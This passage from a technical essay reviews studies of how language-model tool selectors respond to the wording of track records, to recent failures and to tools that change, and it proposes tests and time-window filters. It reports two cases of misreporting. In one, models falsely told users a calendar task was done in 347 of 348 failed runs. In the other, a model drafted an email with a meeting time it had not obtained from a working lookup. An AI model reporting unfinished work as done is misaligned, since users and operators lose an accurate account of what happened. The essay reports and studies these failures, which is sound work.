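These results can't show that seeing both wordings helped. Most of the cards gave new reasons to avoid the gamble, which pushes the models towards the safe option under either wording and so shrinks the gap. The format also changed between the no-card and two-card prompts. A cleaner test would add the missing wording without new facts.

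Both studies also probably make framing look stronger than it would be in tool selection, because neither option was clearly better. In two of the four card scenarios, the safe option and the gamble had the same expected outcome, and in the other two the difference depended on an uncertain probability. That left little besides the wording to guide the choice. When one tool has a better record at the same price, a capable selector has a good reason to pick it under any wording. Framing, like list order, is most likely to change the choice when the tools are closely matched.

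A model can also choose differently when it sees a summary of past results instead of the results themselves. Chandramouli and Gernand describe a comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues (2026), in which conversational models chose differently depending on whether the prompt described the options or showed their past outcomes. An operator who replaces a log of individual calls with "90 per 100" should therefore test this change. Ge and colleagues found that gain and loss wording had no effect on reasoning models in the set-ups they tried. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can reason at length before answering, changed about a third of their recommendations in the study of advice, so a developer shouldn't assume that a reasoning model is unaffected.

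### When the choice stays the same but the probability moves

Some selectors return a probability for each option, and software acts on those probabilities. Framing can then change what the system does even if the preferred option stays the same. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in the decision model Jev.

Jev was given the classic choice between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected value, as in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, and an edited version with a different scenario. In the classic problem, Jev picked the certain option in all 500 runs with gain wording and in 97% of 500 runs with loss wording. In the edited version, it picked the certain option in all 1,000 runs. A tester who looked only at the choices would have concluded that wording hardly affects Jev.

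Loss wording raised the probability of choosing the gamble by an average of 34 percentage points in the classic problem, but lowered it by about 11 points in the edited problem.

Shifts of this size matter when software uses a threshold. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if the probability of the best option is at least 80%, and otherwise passes it to a person. A shift from 83% to 77% changes what the system does, even though the preferred option is the same. In the classic problem, Jev's confidence scores imply that the probability of the certain option fell from about 95% with gain wording to about 60% with loss wording, so a system with an 80% threshold would act alone with the gain wording but ask a person with the loss wording. In the edited problem, the probability rose from about 69% to about 79%, so a system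 with a 75% threshold would act alone only with the loss wording.

The reversal also means that software can't correct for loss wording by always subtracting 34 points from the riskier option. Doing so would have made the error in the edited problem worse. As with list order, a single correction works only if the bias goes in the same direction in nearly all cases, and the study tested just two scenarios. Hundreds of repeated runs make the result for each scenario precise, but they can't show what Jev would do with a third. The researchers also ran the two versions separately, so they can't rule out a change in the service between them.

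For a selector of this kind, the fifth step of outcome reframing should compare probabilities as well as choices, and flag every case where the two wordings produce probabilities on opposite sides of a threshold.

### Asking the model to correct itself

Outcome reframing changes the record before the model reads it. A developer could instead leave the record unchanged and instruct the model to allow for its wording.

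*DeFrame*, a method by Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), uses several model calls and aims to make answers depend less on wording. The model answers the question, considers an alternative wording of it, writes guidelines for a fair answer and uses them to revise its first answer. The method targets social stereotypes. For instance, a model may react differently to the claim that men are more rational than women and to the claim that women are more emotional than men.

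Lim and colleagues tested eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes. *DeFrame* reduced the difference in bias between positive and negative wordings by 92% on average, and the overall bias score by 93%. Some simpler debiasing prompts reduced overall bias but increased the difference between wordings, which is a good reason to measure the two separately.

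These results don't transfer directly to tool selection. The BBQ questions in this test leave out the information needed for an answer, so the right answer is always "Unknown". A model that always gave this answer would score zero on both bias and framing disparity. A method that makes models more cautious will therefore do well on this test, but a selector with two suitable tools needs to pick one. The two wordings of a stereotype are also less exactly equivalent than a success rate and a failure rate that add up to 100%.

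Even if the method worked for track records, there would be little reason to use it on them, because software can convert an 80% success rate into a 20% failure rate without mistakes and with very little computation. The extra model calls make more sense for evidence that software can't convert so easily, such as a user's comment that a tool "usually works".

Hills (2025) proposes a shorter version of the same idea, following each answer with the question in his paper's title, *Could you be wrong*. In his demonstrations, the question led ChatGPT-4o to mention stereotypes or contrary evidence that its first answer had left out. He did not measure whether the question reduces framing effects or improves choices.

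The simplest approach is a single instruction to be objective, but it may do harm. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Each test item came in a control version and a version with added information meant to trigger a bias. The model chose one of 11 percentages, from 0% to 100%, and its answer to the second version counted as accurate if it matched the control answer.

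Both prompts in the table below contain the biasing information. They differ only in that the second begins with an instruction to think carefully and consider only objective facts. The original study calls the second condition "neutral", which could suggest that the biasing information is missing. The figures are averages over the three models for the framing items and for the five kinds of bias where the instruction did the most harm.

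| Kind of bias | Accuracy without the instruction | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | 17.7% | 24.3% |
| Negativity (too much weight on bad news) | 30.8% | 19.2% |
| Halo effect (one good trait colours the rest) | 57.9% | 44.6% |
| Mental accounting (treating money differently by its source or purpose) | 33.4% | 16.8% |
| Disposition effect (selling gains early, keeping losses) | 82.4% | 62.8% |
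| Hyperbolic discounting (too much weight on the near future) | 42.8% | 21.8% |

The gain on framing is small and uncertain. The study sampled 100 items of each kind, so each average comes from about 300 answers, and a difference of 6.6 points is near the limit of what chance could produce. Framing was also among the five most improved of 30 kinds of bias, and the largest gains in a long list tend to be partly due to chance. Even with the instruction, three quarters of the answers to framing items did not match the control.

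The losses are larger and harder to attribute to chance. The negativity result is especially relevant here, because a selector that overweights bad news will overreact to failures in a track record. Huang and colleagues suggest that the instruction may interfere with valid reasoning, but it may instead shift answers in general. The control answers apparently came from prompts without the instruction, so any change the instruction caused would count as an error, even if it would have changed the control answer in the same way. Adding the instruction to the control prompts as well would separate the two explanations.

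All three models are old. A developer who wants to add such an instruction to a current selector should test it on track records and measure more than its effect on framing.

### What leaving the records out would cost

Removing track records altogether would stop their wording from distorting a selector's choices, but the selector would also lose information. In *Agent-as-a-Router*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimate the effect of this loss. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a router that sent each of 2,919 coding tasks to one of eight models. They first measured how well each model did on nine kinds of coding task, using a separate set of tasks, and then ran the router with and without these statistics.

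| Method | Average score | Score per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Router without statistics | 41.41 | 1.97 |
| Router told only the kind of task | 41.18 | 1.81 |
| Router with performance statistics | 47.74 | 1.71 |
| Fixed rule: best model for each kind of task | 47.50 | 3.69 |
| Best model for every single task, known in advance | 57.00 | 8.20 |

The statistics raised the score by 6.3 points, about 40% of the gap between the router without statistics and a perfect choice. Telling the router only the type of task did not help, so the benefit came from the results themselves. Hiding a useful record could easily do more harm than a moderate framing effect.

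The score improved when the router had the statistics, but total spending, calculated from the two columns, also rose by about a third. A record that shows only each model's performance may lead a router to choose expensive models, which is another reason to put prices next to the results.

The fixed rule, which picks the model with the best average for that kind of task, scored almost as well as the router with the same statistics and cost less than half as much. Part of that saving probably comes from avoiding the router's own calls. Wording can't affect a rule that compares stored numbers, so when past results decide the choice, the safest way to prevent a framing effect is to let software compare them. The language model can then read the request and work out which tools are suitable or what kind of task it is, which the rule can't do. This division of work fails when requests don't fall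 into known types or when a tool has too few results of the right kind, and the model then has to weigh the records itself.

Zhou and colleagues didn't vary how they worded the statistics, so their experiment shows that records are useful to a router but doesn't show which form is best.

### Tests on tool selection

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a selector chooses different tools or models when the same track records are presented as failures instead of successes. The closest results show only that tool choice is affected by how other information is presented.

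Wang compared tool listings written in prose with listings that stated capabilities and limits in separate fields. When the right choice depended on a number, such as the largest file a tool could handle, GPT-5.4-nano picked the capable tool 49% of the time if the listings were prose and praised a rival tool. With fields and no sales text, it picked correctly 88% of the time. But it scored 84% with prose that contained no praise, so the fields helped mainly by weakening the effect of the praise. Wang also tested "outcome framing", which in that paper means promises such as "Leave your users delighted", not the presentation of success and failure rates.

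Some of these errors occurred when the model had to convert units. In one task, it had to choose a tool for a 300 MB file, and the two tools had limits of 5 MB and 2 GB. It chose correctly 28% of the time from prose and 70% from fields. Six applications aren't enough to show that the units caused the difficulty, but the result fits the advice to convert all records to the same denominator.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) varied the form in which models saw the cost and privileges of each tool. Without this information, the larger of two Qwen3 models chose a tool with more privileges than the task needed in 55% of 100 scenarios. The rate fell to 32% when the model saw each tool's cost as one of a few bands, but was 60% when a free-text note gave the information. For the smaller model, the rates were 37% with bands and 47% with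 a note. Bands and notes may not have contained exactly the same facts, so part of the difference could be a reasonable response to better information.

The case for reframing outcomes in tool selection rests on arithmetic and on evidence from related tasks. In those tasks, wording can change advice and stated probabilities, and a standard form made advice much more consistent. It is still unknown whether showing both success and failure rates leads to better tool choices.

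A developer can run the missing test on their own selector. It needs two tools with known success rates, priced so that the choice is close, because an obvious winner would hide the effect. The tester shows the records in five ways: both as success rates, both as failure rates, the two mixed versions, and the combined table. If a selector picks A half the time with success rates, detecting a rise to 60% with failure rates takes about 380 independent runs of each version, with the tools in both orders. The test should also include cases where failures do little harm and B is the right choice. Otherwise, a form that only makes the selector avoid failure more often would look like an improvement.

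## Testing whether recent results count too much or too little

A track record also shows when each failure happened, and a selector can give recent failures too much or too little weight. Recency bias makes it drop a good tool after an unlucky call, while perseveration makes it keep calling a tool that no longer works. Each fault needs its own test, because a selector that never changes its choice would pass a test for recency bias, and one that always follows the latest result would pass a test for perseveration.

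### Early and late failures

To test for recency bias, the tester writes two track records for tool A, both with 18 successes in 20 calls. The two failures come first in one record and last in the other. Tool B's record should be nearly as good as A's and stay the same throughout the test. If the tools are stable and the calls are independent, the selector should pick A equally often with either record.

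The prompt has to state that the tools are stable, because if tools can break, late failures are stronger evidence than early ones that the next call will fail. With a 0.1% chance of a break before each call, a single failure hardly matters, as calculated earlier. But after 18 successes and then two failures, there is about a 10% chance that A is broken, and its chance of success on the next call falls to about 81%. If the failures came first, the later successes rule out a break, and the chance of success stays at about 90%.

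The tester should print each record in both chronological and reverse order, and include a version with a warning in the prompt that tools sometimes break permanently. A selector that ignores late failures despite this warning is insensitive to timing, which is a different fault. If the selector picks A 70% of the time when the failures are early, detecting a drop to 60% when they are late requires about 350 independent runs of each version.

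Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, use a formula that puts forgetting and stubbornness on one scale. After *t* results, the evidence from result number *u* gets the weight

e^(−β(*t* − *u*)) if β is positive, and e^(β(*u* − 1)) if β is negative.

At β = 0, every result counts equally. At β = 0.1, a result from ten calls ago counts 37% as much as the latest one. At β = −0.1, the eleventh result counts 37% as much as the first.

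In one task, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the button that shows red most often. That button stays the same throughout a game, so early and recent results should count equally. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced losses from poor use of the evidence by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but reduced losses from poor choices of which button to press by only 3.0 points. A selector that reasons at length may therefore interpret a finished record well but still choose poorly which tools to try.

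### Changing the working tool without notice

To test for perseveration, the tester lets the selector use a reliable tool repeatedly, then makes that tool fail without warning while another one works. The tester then counts the calls until the selector switches, for instance until four of its last five calls go to the working tool. The tester also needs control runs in which nothing changes, because some selectors would have switched anyway.

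The best possible selector doesn't always follow after the first failure. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, calculate the right delay for a game in which a key normally opens a chest on 80% of attempts. With probability ν the chest has changed, and then the key never works but a hammer always does. After *k* failures of the key, the probability that the chest has changed is

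ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^*k*).

If ν is 5%, the probability that the chest has changed is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. Switching to the hammer is better once this probability passes 0.8/1.8, or about 44%, because the hammer is then more likely to work than the key. The best player therefore switches after the second failure. Switching after the first would be recency bias, and trying the key four times would be perseveration. If 30% of chests change, one failure is enough to justify switching.

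The researchers trained small language models on 9 million games by a player who switched with exactly these probabilities. The models copied this behaviour closely, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for winning, then moved these figures to 10% and 77%, closer to the best policy. But when the original games showed the switch in at most 1 in 232 such decisions, the models didn't learn it in any of 90 training runs, and reinforcement learning made the switch even rarer. With four to eight times as much training, the models learned it in 15 of 20 runs.

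This suggests that a selector could perseverate because its training included few cases where a familiar tool stops working and another succeeds. The evidence is indirect, since most of these models had just 10.7 million parameters and were trained only on the game.

### How models weigh recent rewards

Studies of repeated choice have found language models that follow the last result and language models that hardly react to it.

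Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people choose between two options 100 times. After each choice, the player saw what both options had paid. In the most informative task, one option paid 6 in half of the rounds, and the other paid 9 in the remaining rounds. The option that paid 9 was better on average (4.5 against 3), and the result of one round didn't help predict the next.

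When the history was only available as earlier chat messages, both models picked the previous round's winner practically every time. When every prompt listed all past results, they still did so in 87% to 88% of choices, compared with 58% for people. Picking the previous winner earns an average of 3.75 per round, a sixth less than the available reward.

The instructions did not state that the payoffs were stable, so the models might have been treating recent results as signs that the payoffs had changed. Their behavior in another task makes this unlikely. One option in that task gave a gain of 1 in 90% of rounds and a loss of 10 in the rest. After a loss of 10, the models mostly avoided that option for one round and then returned to it. If they had been treating the loss as a sign of a lasting change, they would have stayed away longer.

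Across all four tasks, the models matched the last-winner rule in 78% to 91% of choices, compared with 67% for people. These averages are harder to interpret because, in the task with the rare loss, a player who always picked the risky option would match the rule 90% of the time without reacting to any result.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) reports nearly the opposite behaviour. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 repeatedly chose between two planets, one that held gold 75% of the time and one that held it 25% of the time. Each condition had 200 runs of 100 rounds. At the least random setting, the models switched planets after only 1% to 10% of losses.

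The researchers call this rigid, but one loss is weak evidence against an option that gives a reward 75% of the time. At their best settings, the three models earned 72.7 to 74.2 rewards, compared with 75 expected from always choosing the better planet. The better planet was always Planet X, which the models almost always tried first, so the experiment hardly tested whether they would switch to a better second option. The result with two equally poor planets is more worrying, because in 90% to 97% of runs at the same setting, a model made at least 80% of its choices on one planet. Neither planet was better here, but a selector with the same habit could miss a better tool. Neither planet's reward rate ever changed, so the experiment doesn't measure perseveration.

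The two studies used different models and different feedback. Horowitz and Plonsky showed players what the rejected option would have paid, so it was obvious which option had just paid more. A tool selector normally gets only the result of the tool it called, as in the planet game.

Researchers often summarise such choices by fitting a learning rate α, where each reward *r* changes an option's estimated value from *V* to *V* + α(*r* − *V*). With α = 0.2, a result loses a fifth of its weight every time that option produces a new one. Wang and colleagues estimated average rates between 0.17 and 0.33 for the unequal planets, so even these persistent models appear to discount old results. But a single rate may be too simple. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) found that fitted models with separate learning or choice parameters more often fit best, including those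 with separate rates for results that confirmed a choice and those that went against it. A selector could therefore react strongly to successes and weakly to failures.

Models can also differ in how they respond to recent results on the same task. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four small open models draw cards from decks with different gains and losses. The researchers judged from the models' written reasoning that GPT-oss-20b turned early outcomes into fixed rules, while Llama 3.1 8B kept adjusting to its latest results.

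A test for perseveration, which means sticking with an option after it stops being the better one, has to change which option is better partway through. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained to imitate people's choices in psychology experiments. One option gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swapped after 50 rounds. On average, Centaur shifted only weakly towards the newly better option, and in some runs it never switched.

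### The set-shifting test

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) reports the most detailed test of perseveration in tool choice. Psychologists call the ability to drop a rule that has stopped working "set-shifting", and often test it by asking people to sort cards, then changing the sorting rule without warning. Ye applies the same method to agents by changing the rule for choosing tools.

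In the main experiment, the model gets a request to schedule a meeting on each of up to 90 turns. It has three groups of five tools for finding a free time, all with neutral descriptions. At any moment, every tool in one group succeeds, and every tool in the other two returns a bare failure message.

Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. The software then saves the session and continues it in three copies. A works again in the first copy, B keeps working in the second, and C works for the first time in the third. After turn 65, the software splits each of the two copies with a change into three again. The copies where nothing changes are the controls. The copies share the same history up to the split, so a consistent difference between them must come from the change. Ye ran this procedure 16 times with each of four models.

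The main measure, set-shifting accuracy, is the share of lookup calls that go to the working group in each period after turn 15, multiplied across periods. A model that sends half of its calls to the working group in every period scores 0.25 after two periods and 0.125 after three. The table shows the results when C replaced B after turn 40, with the matching control in the last column.

| Model | Lookup calls to C | Turns with no call to C | Tasks completed | Tasks completed when B kept working |
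|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25% | 13% | 87% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40% | 34% | 66% | 94% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 17% | 39% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 23% | 57% | 39% | 80% |

GPT-5.5 completed the most tasks after the change, although its average accuracy over all nine paths was only 0.14, compared with 0.38 for DeepSeek. It usually called the working group but also called the failing ones. A model that called all three groups once on every turn would complete every task but score only 0.11 after two periods. Extra calls waste time and money, while leaving out the working group makes the task fail. An operator should therefore measure extra calls and failures to call the working group separately instead of relying on the accuracy score.

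A model that leaves out the working group is perseverating only if it had settled on the previous group. Ye checked which runs sent at least 80% of their calls to B just before the change. DeepSeek did so in 12 of 16 runs and Gemini in 10. When these runs later left out C, they almost always went back to B, which is perseveration. MiMo had settled on B in only two runs, so its main problem was learning which group worked.

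In some runs, DeepSeek chose A at the start and ignored both later changes. In one of these runs, every lookup failed, but the model still drafted the email, using a meeting time it took from the output of a time-zone tool.

Models were especially unlikely to switch to a group that had never worked before. MiMo sent 82% of its calls to A when A started working again, but only 17% to C when C first started working. In a small check with GPT-5.5, Ye changed which tools made up C, and the new group still got the lowest share. The earlier history mattered much less. For every model, two paths that ended on B through different groups gave final shares within six percentage points of each other.

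Clearer error messages did not solve the problem. When failed tools returned a message that they were temporarily unavailable, GPT-5.5's accuracy on one path went from 0.06 to 0.05, and DeepSeek's also barely changed, though there were only four or five runs with the new messages. The patterns reappeared in a second agent program, with four runs per model. In six runs, Claude Opus 4.8 behaved like GPT-5.5 when C was new: it completed 99% of tasks but sent only 34% of its calls to C. When A returned, it sent A 97% of its calls.

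### Rivals and complements

Ye also tested whether the models' habits depend on how the tool groups are related. This experiment used four groups for diagnosing software faults and five for cloud storage. In one version, the descriptions presented the groups as rival providers that could all do the same task. In the other, each group supplied a different part of the information.

Presenting the tools as rivals made models call fewer groups in 53 of 64 matched pairs of runs. For cloud storage, GPT-5.5 went from calling all five groups per turn to calling 1.15, and its accuracy rose from 0.00 to 0.28. Gemini also called fewer groups, going from 3.47 to 1.23, but it tended to settle on one that didn't work, so its accuracy only reached 0.04.

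Ye calls this "set framing", but it isn't a framing effect as defined earlier, because the two versions describe different facts. In the complementary version, the model is told that it needs all the groups to get complete information, and the tools' outputs change to match. Calling every group is then a sensible way to follow the instructions, even though it lowers the accuracy score. Operators should therefore state plainly when several tools are substitutes. Improving one tool's description, as in the experiments on wording, doesn't provide this information.

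### Stay after success, switch after failure

Ye then added a short policy to the prompt, instructing the model to reuse the tool that succeeded most recently, switch to another group as soon as a tool failed, and avoid mixing groups within a turn. The table compares 16 runs per model without the policy and 8 with it. The last two columns cover the paths that ended with C as the working group.

| Model | Accuracy without policy | Accuracy with policy | Turns with no call to C, without policy | Turns with no call to C, with policy |
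|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |

GPT-5.5's score of 0.86 is about as high as this policy can reach. Even a model that follows the policy perfectly wastes one call on the old group after each change and, half the time, another on the wrong alternative. With one successful lookup per turn, it would average about 0.87 over the nine paths. GPT-5.5 was already completing most tasks, so part of its gain comes from making fewer unnecessary calls.

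The two weaker models barely changed. Ye suggests stronger prompts, outside control or further training for them, but tested none of these. Outside control looks easy in this case, because ordinary software can record which group last succeeded and offer the model only that one.

The policy works so well in this test because a working tool never fails. A single failure proves that the group of working tools has changed, so switching immediately is always right. The policy does much worse with tools that sometimes fail by chance, which Ye leaves to future work.

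Take tools A and B again, with success rates of 90% and 80%. The rule leaves A after 10% of calls and B after 20%. In the long run it must leave each tool equally often, so if *a* is the share of calls to A, then

0.1 × *a* = 0.2 × (1 − *a*),

which gives *a* = 2/3. The rule succeeds on 2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 80% = 86.7% of calls, against 90% for staying with A. That is 33 extra failures per 1,000 calls, and only a little better than picking at random, which succeeds on 85%.

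The rule also does badly when a tool stops working permanently. If A fails this way, the rule switches to B after one failed call but returns to A every time B fails. One call in six then goes to A, and the overall success rate is 66.7%, compared with 80% for staying with B.

The rule uses only the last result, so it accumulates no evidence about which tool is better. Requiring two failures in a row before each switch raises the success rate with two stable tools to 87.9%, because the rule then switches away from A only about once every 110 calls. However, when a tool really breaks, this requirement causes at least one more failed call. Choosing the length of a time window involves the same trade-off.

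Some models may already behave like this without instructions. In the chat version of the repeated-choice experiment, 88% of GPT-4o mini's choices matched a rule of staying after a success and switching after a failure. Adding Ye's policy to such a model's prompt would strengthen this tendency, which is harmful when failures are often due to chance.

### Reusing a tool without regard to its results

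A selector may call a tool again just because it has called that tool before, whatever the result was. *Tool Selection Bias Amplifies in Multi-turn User–Agent Interactions* (2026) introduces TBMT, a benchmark for tool choice over several turns of a conversation, and reports that earlier choices led models to reuse the same tools repeatedly. The effect persisted when other exchanges came in between, and it could even lead a model to pick a wrong tool. The paper also proposes TBFAIR, which reportedly reduces the bias while leaving valid tool calls intact. TBFAIR alters a small fraction of the model's neurons, so developers who only call a hosted model can't use it.

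Reuse alone doesn't show that a selector has misjudged any results. If a weather service worked an hour ago, calling it again is reasonable and may keep the answers in a consistent format. Even three identical choices in a row, which Ho and colleagues count as the start of "lock-in", are weak evidence of misjudgment, because a player drawing from four decks at random would on average begin such a run at about the nineteenth draw.

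The task itself can also make the sequence of tools predictable. Jia and Li (2026), in *AutoTool*, analysed 6,014 actions by a model in a simulated science laboratory. "Go to" was followed by "look around" 88.7% of the time, which is a sensible step after entering a room. Knowing the two previous actions reduced the uncertainty about the next from 3.50 to 1.93 bits. The AutoTool method uses these patterns to skip some calls to the language model, which cut costs by up to 30% with similar progress on the tasks. The researchers call the pattern "tool usage inertia", but it is very different from staying with a tool that has failed.

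A tester can separate a selector's tendency to reuse an option from its response to results by editing a conversation in which the selector called A. The call succeeds in one version and fails in another. Two more versions present the same success or failure as an entry in A's track record, with no earlier call by the selector. If the selector chooses A more often after its own successful call than after the same success in the track record, the difference is the effect of reuse. If it chooses A equally often after its own failed and successful calls, the results aren't affecting its choice.

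### Outdated experience that still looks successful

All these tests assume that the selector can see failures. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied changes that produce no error. In one example, a calendar service renames its "attendees" field to "guests". A model that has used the old name successfully sees the new one in the tool's definition but writes "attendees" again. The service accepts the request, ignores the unknown field and stores a meeting without participants. The model then tells the user that it has scheduled the meeting.

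This experiment tests how models call a tool rather than which tool they choose, but the cause resembles perseveration, in which a model keeps using a method that worked before the facts changed. The researchers tested six models on small calendar, task-list and email services. To gain experience, each model first completed a similar task itself, on either the current version of the service (valid experience) or the other version (outdated experience). When the documentation gave the range of a number but not its meaning, such as whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest, models succeeded in 63% of final tasks without experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with outdated experience.

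With complete documentation, models without experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, depending on the kind of change, but those with outdated experience still succeeded in only 26% to 49%. Experienced models searched the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs. Their success rate fell from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten.

Neither the stay-or-switch rule nor a track record helps here, because the log shows only accepted requests. In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the model reported the task as done. An operator who counts accepted requests or the model's reports as successes would record a perfect or near-perfect score for a method that no longer works. The log has to record whether the intended change happened.

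Xu and colleagues tried several simple remedies, with mixed results. A notice that the service had changed, together with version numbers in the tool descriptions, raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation raised it to 99% when placed next to the request, but lowered it to 29% when placed in the general system prompt. With incomplete documentation, the same instruction next to the request left success at 25%, because the answer was missing.

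Checking the result worked more broadly. When the instructions told models to read back what the service had stored and correct any mistakes, success rose to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation. This took 6.5 and 10.6 model calls per task, respectively, compared with about three for models with valid experience. Having the service return the stored object after every write took fewer calls, 4.6 per task, and raised success from 45% to 79%. The services in this study were synthetic, each with one silent change, so these effects may be larger or smaller in live systems.

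The study also suggests that invented histories can skew these tests. When the researchers wrote the earlier task themselves and included a step that checked the result, models copied the check, and 88% succeeded despite the outdated method. When models completed the earlier task themselves, only 46% succeeded. A tester should therefore let the selector build its own history where possible, and edit only the result under study.

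## Choosing how much past performance to count

A tool's results from a year ago may come from a version that no longer exists, while its last five results mostly reflect luck. An operator who uses track records therefore has to decide how far back to count. A time-window filter is a rule that selects which past results count, by their age or number. Counting every recorded result is also a choice of window, and that window is often too long.

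### Five filters

Here, *r*₁ is a candidate's latest result, *r*₂ is the one before it, and so on, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Each of the first three filters in the table produces a score, and an operator can add either of the last two filters to any of the first three.

| Filter | Formula or rule |
|---|---|
| Last *n* results | (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) / *n* |
| Last *t* hours | successes in the last *t* hours / calls in the last *t* hours |
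| Fading weights | (*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …) / (1 + γ + γ² + …), with γ between 0 and 1 |
| Minimum number | rank the candidate only if at least *m* results count |
| Reset | when a test detects a change, delete the results from before it |

Counting a fixed number of recent results can include old ones, while counting only results from a recent period can leave too few to judge a tool. If a tool gets two calls a week, its last 25 results go back three months, and a 24-hour window is usually empty. An operator can combine the two limits, for example by counting the last 100 results but none older than a month.

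With fading weights, no result drops out completely. A result's weight halves after about ln 2 / (1 − γ) newer results, or 35 for γ = 0.98. With this γ, the weighted average of a long record has about as much random error as the plain average of the last 99 results, because (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) = 99.

Resetting a tool's history requires a test for whether its performance has changed. Suppose the software checks tool A, which normally succeeds on 90% of calls, after every block of 20 calls and deletes its history if six or more of them failed. Even if A's performance hasn't changed, chance triggers a reset in 1.1% of blocks, deleting a good record about once in 1,800 calls. The test detects large, sudden drops more reliably than small declines. If A drops to 50%, the next full block triggers a reset 98% of the time, but if A drops to 75%, already worse than tool B at 80%, a block triggers a reset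 only 38% of the time.

### What the length of the window costs

As long as tools don't change, a short window creates recency bias because it ignores old results that are as informative as new ones. Ye's stay-or-switch policy is an extreme case, with a window of one result. A longer window reduces the bias but delays the response when a tool does change.

Tools A and B show the size of both effects. With *n* results for each tool, the difference between their averages has an expected value of 0.1 and a standard deviation of

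√((0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / *n*) = 0.5 / √*n*.

With 25 results each, the standard deviation is 0.1, as large as the difference, so by the normal approximation B looks better about 16% of the time. With 100 results each, B looks better about 2% of the time, and with 400 almost never.

Now suppose A drops to 50%. After *k* further calls to A, its expected average over the last *n* results is 0.9 − 0.4 × *k*/*n*. This falls below B's 80% once *k* is more than a quarter of *n*. That takes 7 calls with a window of 25 results, 26 with a window of 100, and 101 with a window of 400.

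Each call to B loses 0.1 successes while A is good, and each call to A loses 0.3 after A's success rate drops. The table adds up these losses over a stable period that ends with one drop.

| Window per tool | 200 stable calls, then a drop | 1,000 stable calls, then a drop | 20,000 stable calls, then a drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 results | 5 extra failures | 18 | 319 |
| 100 results | 8 | 10 | 53 |
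| 400 results | 30 | 30 | 30 |

No window is best in all three columns. The shortest is best when drops are frequent and the longest when they are rare, so an operator needs some estimate of how often tools change to choose a sensible length. The numbers are rough because they are calculated from the expected average rather than the actual one. They also apply only if fresh results keep arriving for both tools, even the one the selector isn't calling.

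Fading weights respond somewhat faster to a large drop. With γ = 0.98, A's expected average falls below 80% after 15 calls, while a window of 100, which has about the same random error, takes 26. The advantage disappears for small drops. If A falls only to 78%, fading weights take 89 calls and the window takes 84, because 13% of the faded average still comes from before the drop after 100 new results.

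### Bandit algorithms

The filters produce a score, but a separate rule has to choose which tool to call. Bandit algorithms can make this choice, learning which option gives the highest reward by trying them. At each step, the algorithm picks one option and normally sees only that option's result. Researchers measure its performance by regret, the reward it loses by not always choosing the option that is best at the time.

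A well-known family, called UCB for "upper confidence bound", adds a bonus to the average of each option that it has tried only a few times. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) analyses two versions for options that change. Discounted UCB uses fading weights, while sliding-window UCB counts only the last τ calls. In the standard form of the second, once τ calls have passed, the score of an option that received *N* of them is

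average over those *N* results + √(2 ln τ / *N*).

The algorithm picks the option with the highest score. If *N* is zero, the score is infinite, so the algorithm has to try that option again.

The bonus is large, so this formula explores a lot when the window is short. With tools A and B and a window of 100 calls, the two scores are about equal when 61 of the calls went to A and 39 to B. The algorithm therefore settles near that split and succeeds on about 86% of calls, compared with 85% for picking at random. A gets about 75% of the calls with a window of 1,000 and about 91% with a window of 10,000. Many practical routers use a much smaller bonus.

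Thompson sampling instead explores by representing the uncertainty about each option as a probability distribution, drawing a random value from each distribution and picking the option with the highest draw. An option with few past results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces a draw high enough to be picked.

### What the guarantees assume

The usual guarantees for windowed algorithms describe options whose average payoff stays constant, then jumps, then stays constant again. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, a 2019 paper on resets, gives the settings behind the known guarantees. According to *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019), for *T* calls with Υ changes, they are

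τ = 2√(*T* ln *T* / Υ) and γ = 1 − √(Υ/*T*) / 4.

For 10,000 calls, this gives a window of about 607 calls if there is one change, 192 if there are ten and 61 if there are a hundred. The window counts calls to all options together, so it may include only a few results for a rarely used tool.

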